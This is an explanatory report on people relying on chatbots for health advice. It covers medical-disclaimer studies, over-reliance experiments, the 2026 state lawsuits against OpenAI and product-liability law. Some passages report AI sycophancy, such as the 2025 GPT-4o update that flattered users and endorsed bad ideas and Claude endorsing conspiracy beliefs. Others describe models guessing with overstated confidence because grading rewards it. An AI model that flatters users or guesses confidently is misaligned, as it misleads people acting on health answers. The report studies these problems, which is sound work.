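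There are good reasons to train a model to help. Someone who asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin and is told only "ask your doctor" may take the ibuprofen anyway. The best answer would tell her that the combination can cause serious bleeding and that she should speak to a pharmacist first. But when a model nearly always answers, people can no longer infer from a reply that it could handle the question.

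#### Fluency and confidence

Training can make a model sound surer than it should. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed this on a multiple-choice test. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the probabilities it gave its answers matched how often they were correct, but the match was much worse afterwards.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argued that models hallucinate partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. The researchers proposed penalizing errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive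 only when *p* is above 75 percent. A developer could set a higher penalty for questions about drugs than for questions about films. This would fix the incentive in tests, but users who prefer a firm answer would still reward the model for giving one.

#### Memory

In 2024, OpenAI added a memory feature that lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations. According to Florida's complaint, the feature was on by default and OpenAI marketed it as making ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat". Florida alleges that it deepens users' engagement and simulates a personal connection.

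Memory can also make answers safer. If the woman had mentioned warfarin in March and asked about back pain in June, only a chatbot that had kept that information could warn her. But after a few conversations in which the chatbot brings up her medicines, she may come to expect this and might stop listing them, and she would not know if one were missing from its memory.

#### A human-like manner

Chatbots write "I", express sympathy and take turns in conversation as a person would. Florida alleges that OpenAI uses this manner to seduce people into sharing information, and that ChatGPT presents itself as a friend. Kentucky's complaint against Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, also raises the service's human-like design. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first by a state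 over an AI chatbot.

A chatbot's polite conversational tone probably affects reliance less when someone asks a single question about a painkiller than when they talk to it for months about loneliness or fear. It may still affect whether the person with the painkiller question checks the answer, because people learn to judge doctors partly by their manner, and a chatbot can sound like a patient, well-informed doctor however good or bad its answer is.

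#### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also wrote that it had come to recognize how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

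Florida's complaint describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate people into longer conversations. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is evidence against this, at least as a description of what the company intended in April 2025. The complaint also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. Sycophancy is a greater danger when a question shows which answer the user hopes for. For example, "I can take ibuprofen with this, right?" is more likely to get a wrong "yes" than "Can I take ibuprofen with this?"

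### Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers

A disclaimer in the answer is much harder to miss than one in the terms. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models' answers include one. They collected 500 medical questions that people ask online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety and interactions, mental health, and test results. They put each question three times to models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They also asked models that can read images to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions.

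The researchers counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. By this definition, the share of answers to the written questions that included a disclaimer fell every year.

| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8 percent of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1 percent.

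The overall decline in disclaimers is convincing, but the yearly figures depend on very few models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2 percent of answers. If the researchers weighted that year's nine models equally, it accounted for about 6.4 points of the 7.5 percent average, so most of the others had nearly stopped giving disclaimers. The result for images is less reliable. The paper gives an average of 1.05 percent for 2025, but Gemini 2.0 Flash alone had rates between 26.0 and 68.8 percent, and a simple average of the four models' reported rates is about 10 percent. That would still be a fall from 19.6 percent in 2023.

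The decline in disclaimers hardly matters for the woman on warfarin, because models almost never gave them on questions like hers. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 percent of those about drug safety and interactions. The 2025 models gave none in that category. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have focused on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimated the liability from clinical errors.

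They did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, though it is arguably more useful to a patient than a statement that the model isn't a doctor. An answer that sent her to a pharmacist could still have been counted as having no disclaimer. They also tested the models through the programming interfaces that software companies use, so the results may differ from what people see in the apps. The tests ended in April 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models.

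The researchers also found that models which read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Developers may have removed the disclaimers because the models had improved, or the correlation may only reflect their release dates, since newer models tend to be more accurate and give fewer disclaimers. A more accurate model needs a warning less often, but its users are also less likely to be on guard when it is wrong. The next section covers whether people would heed the warning.

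### When promotion becomes deception

American law prohibits deceptive business practices even if no one is physically hurt. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Many states' consumer laws follow the same approach, and Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations.

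A representation can be express or implied. The advertisement in the blood-thinner example makes no express promise about medical questions, but viewers may infer from it that the chatbot is suitable for answering them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so not having tested the claim is no defence.

Regulators then consider the overall impression, often called the net impression, that the promotion leaves on a reasonable consumer. If a company targets a particular group, such as sick people, regulators consider how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. They disregard obvious exaggeration because reasonable people don't believe it. Altman's "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" may count as such exaggeration. A claim that a model is the company's best for health questions is more specific, and a statement that it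 scored 60 percent on HealthBench is a factual claim.

Small print is part of the overall impression but often fails to change it. In its statement, the FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had mailed small businesses and individuals cheques for about $3.50. Small print on the back disclosed that cashing the cheque meant subscribing to an internet service. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive because it looked like a refund, even though the disclosure was true. About 225,000 recipients cashed the cheques, and fewer than 1 percent of them used the service.

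A "not medical advice" disclaimer in a chatbot's terms is further from the advertisement than the fine print was from the front of the cheque. The disclaimer under ChatGPT's text box is closer to the point of use and would help OpenAI more. But the FTC also takes the view that a company can break the law by attracting a customer with a misleading claim, even if she learns the truth before she buys.

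A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material, so a developer that advertised a chatbot for health questions would struggle to argue that the claim made no difference. It would be harder to show that a claim about ChatGPT helping with recipes is material.

### DoNotPay and Pieces Technologies

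DoNotPay marketed its online service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and told people they could use it to sue for assault without a lawyer and to generate valid legal documents. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's output matched the work of a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check the legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. The final order, from early 2025, required it to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

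OpenAI has never called ChatGPT a lawyer or a doctor, and it has tested its models extensively on medical questions. The FTC's reasoning would apply to OpenAI only if its marketing implied more than those tests support. Saying that a model helps people prepare for an appointment is therefore fairly safe. An advertisement showing someone settling a medical question with ChatGPT alone is riskier, because a benchmark such as HealthBench does not measure what happens to people who act on the answers.

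Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarizes patients' conditions for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without a fine. For five years, Pieces must explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, unless an independent auditor supports its claims. It must also tell customers about the product's intended use and any harmful uses or misuses it knows of or could reasonably know of.

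That last condition requires the developer to describe foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, which is easier for a tool that writes hospital summaries than for a chatbot that answers anything. The condition on accuracy measures would be easier to apply to such a chatbot. A developer that advertised a HealthBench score could also disclose that another model graded the replies, and how often the replies omitted a warning the doctors considered essential.

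### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

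Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI knows Americans use ChatGPT to manage their healthcare, and that the company's publicity has led them to believe ChatGPT can diagnose illness. As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a study in which members of the public who used chatbots did no better at identifying a condition than those who did not. In one extreme case, two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

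This evidence is directly relevant to health claims, although the same study found that the models did far better when the researchers themselves gave them the full case. Some of Florida's other evidence is weaker. For example, an error rate of about 45 percent on news questions does little to show whether an advertisement for farm planning was misleading.

Florida also pleads unfairness, a separate ground from deception. It alleges that the harm is substantial, that people cannot reasonably avoid it and that it outweighs the product's benefits. OpenAI's warnings matter most to whether the harm is avoidable, because a clear warning may give people a way to avoid it. The claim that the harm outweighs all of ChatGPT's benefits looks hard to prove, because hundreds of millions of people use the product, mostly without incident.

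Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The suits therefore show broad political support, but not that eight independent investigations reached the same result.

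The main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. Another, more relevant to reliance, is that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, encouragement of delusions, and assistance with suicide and violence. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, which earned people's trust, and that ChatGPT then gave them harmful answers.

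The states rely on somewhat different laws and facts. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI told people ChatGPT was safe while knowing of serious risks (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The state is seeking $10,000 per violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. Nebraska is suing under two general consumer laws and a law on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Opsahl reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict use. That accusation resembles a product liability claim more than a complaint about advertising.

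OpenAI's reply concentrates on children and doesn't address the allegation that it oversold ChatGPT's reliability to adults. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company points to "industry-leading age-specific protections" that it says many competitors lack, concedes that no system can be perfect, and asks for policies that cover the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before that launch. The states answer that it is far from clear the current version is safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media has reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

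The states also say the harms were foreseeable. A deception claim does not require foreseeability, since a promotion can mislead people in ways its maker never expected, but it matters for negligence and for some of the penalties. Evidence may come from a separate investigation led by New York and California. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York has issued a subpoena for documents on OpenAI's advertising, its efforts to keep users engaged and its handling of health data. OpenAI says it is cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Internal research on how people interpreted the health posts would reveal more about the overall impression the posts gave than either side's reading of them.

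If the states win, courts could order OpenAI to pay penalties and to change its advertising or product. But Florida's deceptive practices statute does not cover claims for personal injury or death, so a patient there who was harmed by taking ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice would have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence or product liability.

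## What people use general-purpose models for and how far they rely on them

Florida alleges that OpenAI knows people use ChatGPT to manage their healthcare, and OpenAI's published figures support this. Usage data doesn't show whether those people rely on the answers, because it counts someone who checks with a pharmacist the same as someone who takes the pill without checking.

### What people ask about

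The best-known study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. It used automated classifiers to analyze a representative sample of consumer conversations. Harvard's HBS AI Institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI gives 1.5 million in its own summary. The institute also notes that none of the researchers saw the content of any message. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total.

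Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of ChatGPT conversations, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Practical guidance stayed at around 29 percent, while seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent and writing declined. People can usually judge a draft letter by reading it, but they are often less able to judge guidance because they asked for it without knowing the answer.

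OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare. A quarter of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users ask about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours. That is about the share to expect if conversations were spread evenly across the week, because a clinic open from eight to five on weekdays is closed for 73 percent of it.

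Microsoft's study *It's About Time* (2025) covered 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2025. Health was the leading topic on phones at every hour of the day, while work and technology dominated on computers during office hours.

In a separate study of emotional support, published in June 2025, Anthropic classed 2.9 percent of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which people sought such things as advice, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play. Some long counselling conversations turned into companionship, although the users had not come for that. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the report Anthropic's first formal acknowledgment of this use.

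A newer study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covers personal decisions in general. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27 percent were about health and wellness, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent personal finance. So about 1.6 percent of the 639,000 conversations sought personal guidance on health. Claude's users may ask about health less often than ChatGPT's, but the two companies also counted different things.

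### What automated classification can miss

Anthropic excluded requests for objective information from its count of conversations seeking personal guidance. It would probably have counted "Should I take ibuprofen for my back?" but might not have counted "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?", even though the woman in the blood-thinner example could act on either answer. Anthropic also recorded only the most prominent subject of each conversation, so a long talk about leaving a job because of back pain, with one question about painkillers, might count as career advice.

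Classifiers also make mistakes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, compared its classifiers with human labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.82 for whether a chat was for work, coursework or personal purposes, but only 0.55 for whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something. Only 35 percent of the conversations labelled as expressing, the category closest to emotional support, belonged in that category. OpenAI's classifier may do better, but outsiders can't check its labels against the original chats.

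Rare events are especially hard to count. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users write about planning suicide, and a classifier finds 12 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. About 10 of its 22 flags will be false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and says it tolerates some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

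Microsoft Research has tried giving the classifier more context. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model reads all of a user's conversations and writes a short profile, then uses the profile to label each conversation. This could distinguish a pharmacy student's question about warfarin from a patient's, but it gives users somewhat less privacy.

Outside researchers can study how people use ChatGPT without company data by using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses WildChat, and its categories include healthcare and legal matters. But the people in WildChat agreed to share their chats, and those with the most painful questions may have declined.

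Classifiers cannot directly observe what happens after a chat ends. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs of it. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, found evidence in 0.048 percent of the conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018 percent, they found that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

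### A small percentage of 800 million people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of its weekly users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment. Multiplying its percentages by 800 million users gives the number of people.

| What the conversations contain | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
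| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| A health question (January 2026 figure) | 25% | 200 million |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. The estimates are also uncertain, and a change of 0.01 percentage points moves the result by 80,000 people. News coverage tended to omit these caveats. The Australian Psychological Society's headline, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, presents an estimate of users showing possible signs of distress as a count of people in distress. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are ill or suicidal.

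A developer cannot dismiss a use because it is rare. OpenAI described conversations with possibly suicidal users as "extremely rare", which is true as a percentage, but they involve 1.2 million people a week. That many people still need a plan, and OpenAI made one with help from more than 170 clinicians.

### Measuring over-reliance

A simple measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that users accept. If a chatbot gives 50 people a wrong answer and 40 act on it, the rate is 80 percent. Researchers also need to measure the share of correct outputs that users accept, because a person who ignores everything a chatbot writes has an over-reliance rate of zero but gets no benefit from it. The gap between the two rates shows how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

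*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by the Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave, describes experiments in which people followed a chatbot's wrong advice nearly as often as its correct advice. Participants were given puzzles that tempt people towards an obvious wrong answer, and a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on more than half of the trials. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, those who did so followed correct advice over 90 percent of the time and wrong advice about 80 percent of the time.

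Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time. Time pressure and rewards for correct answers changed how well people did, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. These rates may not apply to questions about medicines. People may check answers more carefully when their health is at stake than when a mistake on a puzzle hurts nobody, or less carefully if they feel ill and can't judge the answer.

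Evidence suggests that people also follow chatbots' advice on personal matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships and later reported following its advice. The experiment measured reliance, not over-reliance, since much of the advice may have been good.

The number of people who act on a wrong answer is the number who ask, multiplied by the error rate and the over-reliance rate. Suppose one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 200 million weekly health users gets a dangerously wrong answer. Then 16,000 people a week act on it if 80 percent accept it, and 10,000 do if half accept it. This error rate is hypothetical, and the true one could be much lower. Even at one in a million, 100 to 160 people would act on such an answer every week.

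### When the model knows the answer and the user does not

The Oxford-led study that Florida cites, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues), found a different kind of failure. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two each of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

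When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

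Some of the loss happened because users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. More was lost between the model's reply and the user's answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66 to 73 percent of conversations, so in at least roughly three out of ten conversations, the model mentioned one and the user did not include it in the answer. Models also suggested wrong conditions alongside the right ones, and users were poor at choosing between them.

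This is closer to under-reliance than over-reliance and complicates the assumption that users believe whatever a chatbot tells them. A developer can't fix it with a stronger warning, which might lead people to discard even more of the correct suggestions. For the woman on warfarin, the equivalent risk is that she never mentions the drug, or that she doesn't take in a warning about bleeding that is fourth in a list.

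The data come from August to October 2024, and current models are far better. They may also be better at asking for missing details, which would reduce part of the problem. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, and people who are actually ill may take more care, or may panic. But the study's criticism of testing methods does not depend on old models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right. Language models simulating patients also got better results than the real participants did. A developer therefore cannot tell from exam scores and simulations alone how well its users will do.

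### Whether warnings change what people do

A warning can prevent harm only if it makes a person doubt the answer, check it, and act on what they find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of these steps and found that most measure only the last, so it is often unclear at which step a warning failed. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects.

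In one experiment they review, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis, some with the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and some without. The warning had no detectable effect on how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements.

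In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied the position of a disclaimer in short advisory paragraphs rather than in a live chatbot. Fifty-two people rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, and the differences were not statistically significant. People reported moderate influence from a disclaimer that did not exist, so the ratings reveal little about real disclaimers and are a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether warnings work on them.

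Results are also mixed for stating the model's uncertainty about a particular answer, which should help more because people could then doubt only the uncertain answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, but explanations of the uncertainty did not change how much they said they relied on the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), displaying an uncertainty score for the whole answer lowered people's average confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5, with about the same drop whether the model was right or wrong.

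*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with the same problem, in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the answers, but no more accurate. A warning like that reduces over-reliance by reducing all reliance. It could stop the woman from taking ibuprofen on bad advice, but it could also lead her to ignore good advice not to take it. The paper also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. This is useful if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but assistant training can make that match worse.

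More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in three subject areas, where describing the kinds of cases an AI tends to get wrong helped people catch its errors. Kim, Vaughan and Liao found that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers, which fits this pattern because a link makes checking easier. A chatbot might tell the woman that it sometimes misses interactions with blood thinners and link to her medicine's leaflet. But the evidence for such targeted warnings is still thin, and no study in the review compared high-risk and low-risk topics within one experiment.

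These experiments put the warning next to or near the answer. If a warning directly below the conversation has no detectable effect on medical students, a sentence in the terms is unlikely to change what patients do, though it may still matter legally.

### People who check, and people who benefit

In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22 percent of people who sought guidance from Claude mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Those who mentioned other sources may have consulted them before asking Claude, so the figure doesn't show that they checked Claude's answers.

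People who trust a chatbot do not always follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a donation decision after talking to an AI, after talking to another person, or with no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. People may have firmer views about charity than about drug interactions, so this is only modest evidence about health advice.

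The best evidence on real patients comes from *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot nearly always attached cautions when it discussed antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests freely. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and raised the share with tests by 2.7 points, from 23 percent.

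Only 17 percent of patients offered the chatbot used it. Chen and colleagues estimate that for those who did, prescriptions fell by 27 percentage points and tests rose by 16. They found no sign of worse health in the short term, and some of the prescriptions not written were probably unnecessary. But patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their doctors and less inclined to follow their advice. The trial shows that a developer's cautious design can change what happens to patients even when, unlike in the case of the woman with back pain, a doctor is present to make the final decision.

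Relying on a chatbot that is usually right can leave people better off even if they accept nearly all its mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46 percent of puzzles right. With it, they got 71 percent right when its advice was correct and 31 percent when it was wrong. If the chatbot is correct with probability *p*, average accuracy is 71*p* + 31(1 − *p*), which exceeds 46 once *p* is above 37.5 percent. Current models easily exceed that threshold on ordinary health questions. But this average counts every error equally, and advice that leads to a stomach bleed is much worse than a slightly unhelpful suggestion about stretching.

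OpenAI's healthcare report describes a case almost opposite to the woman's. Rich Kaplan, who has a rare clotting disease, gave ChatGPT a list of his medications and the over-the-counter products he planned to take, and it flagged kidney risks and possible interactions. OpenAI chose the story to promote its product, and the story doesn't show how often ChatGPT gets such questions wrong. But the benefit is plausible. Anthropic also reports that some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

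### From foreseeable use to known use

A company has actual knowledge of a foreseeable use when it learns that people use the product that way. Chatbot developers can easily learn this because, unlike a drill maker, they can record everything their customers do with the product.

Logs alone show only that the company had the information. Classifying them puts that information in a form its staff can read. Once OpenAI published the share of its users who ask about health, it could no longer plausibly call such questions unexpected, and a claimant could quote the figures against it. OpenAI had reason to stress how large this use was, because it released the figures in a document in which it also asked for a clearer regulatory path for consumer AI medical devices.

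Anthropic's 2026 report goes further by recording questions about medication doses. It also states that Claude "is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care". That statement is compatible with the questions if it describes what Anthropic built Claude to do, but the report makes it hard to argue that Anthropic did not expect people to ask. Anthropic says that Claude acknowledged its limits in these conversations and recommended human help, and that the company plans new tests for high-stakes subjects. This would be useful evidence in Anthropic's defence, since it suggests the company responded to what it learned.

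Developers can also know how their models fail. In an October 2025 post, OpenAI reported testing GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August version met the company's own standards 27 percent of the time, and the new version did so 92 percent of the time. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the 27 percent figure does not mean that the older model failed most users in distress. But someone harmed in September 2025 would want to know when OpenAI first saw that figure.

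Some systems identify risk in a single conversation while it is happening. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun sending chats with signs of acute distress to a model that follows its safety rules more consistently. Such a flag is more specific than a weekly percentage because it identifies one person's chat. But perhaps no employee has read the chat, and it is debatable whether an automated flag means the company knows about the risk.

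Incident reports are less useful for estimating how often something happens, but they can link an answer to what a person did and to the injury that followed. They reach developers as complaints, feedback on individual replies, doctors' published case reports and lawsuits. Suppose a pharmacist told a developer that its chatbot had approved ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin. A second patient with the same injury would have a much stronger case than the first, because the developer would already have known about that specific error.

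A company that studies its users closely produces evidence that others can use against it, which gives companies a reason not to look so that they can claim ignorance. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more than they had to, and a rule that punished them for it would discourage the research. Companies also have commercial reasons to study how people use their models. OpenAI saw people using ChatGPT for health, a use that its terms disclaimed, and built ChatGPT Health for it. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) observed that the new features formalized what many people were already doing.

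## Foreseeable misuse in American product liability law

A developer that counts its users' health questions can hardly argue that it did not expect them. But foreseeability is only one of several issues in an American product liability case.

Product liability is mostly state law, and judges have made much of it case by case, so the details differ between states. Courts borrow heavily from the Restatements of Torts, which summarize case law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes them. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it.

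Under Massachusetts's model jury instructions, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), the claimant must first prove that the defendant sold or made the product, that she used it in a way the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, that it was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the defendant's hands, and that this condition caused her harm. Jurors consider defences only after she has proved all four. Before jurors reach these questions, a court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product, which the next section covers. If it isn't, the claimant can still sue for negligence, where much of the same case law applies.

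### From intended use to foreseeable use

William Greenman was making a chalice on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed weak set screws, which let ordinary vibration loosen the machine's grip. A jury awarded him $65,000, and the Supreme Court of California upheld the award in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). The court ruled that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone, if it knew that people would use the product without inspecting it for defects. Greenman only had to show that he was using the Shopsmith "in a way it was intended to be used" and that a defect he didn't know about had made it unsafe.

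The plaintiff in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) was using a lathe for its ordinary purpose, so the court had no reason to consider other uses. Manufacturers could still read the phrase "intended use" in the opinion as a limit on their liability. But the opinion rests partly on courts' refusal to let a manufacturer "define the scope of its own responsibility for defective products", which a manufacturer could do if its own statements determined the intended use.

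In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, decided by the Eighth Circuit in 1968, a head-on collision had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into Erling Larsen's head. He claimed that the steering's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors replied that the intended use of a car does not include collisions, whether or not the maker can foresee them. Another federal appeals court had accepted that argument in *Evans v. General Motors* in 1966.

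The Eighth Circuit called this reading of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". Collisions are an inevitable part of driving, even though cars are not made to collide, and the court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. General Motors had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries a crash would cause, but did not have to build a crash-proof car. Larsen could therefore pursue his negligence claim. The court that decided *Evans* abandoned that decision in 1977.

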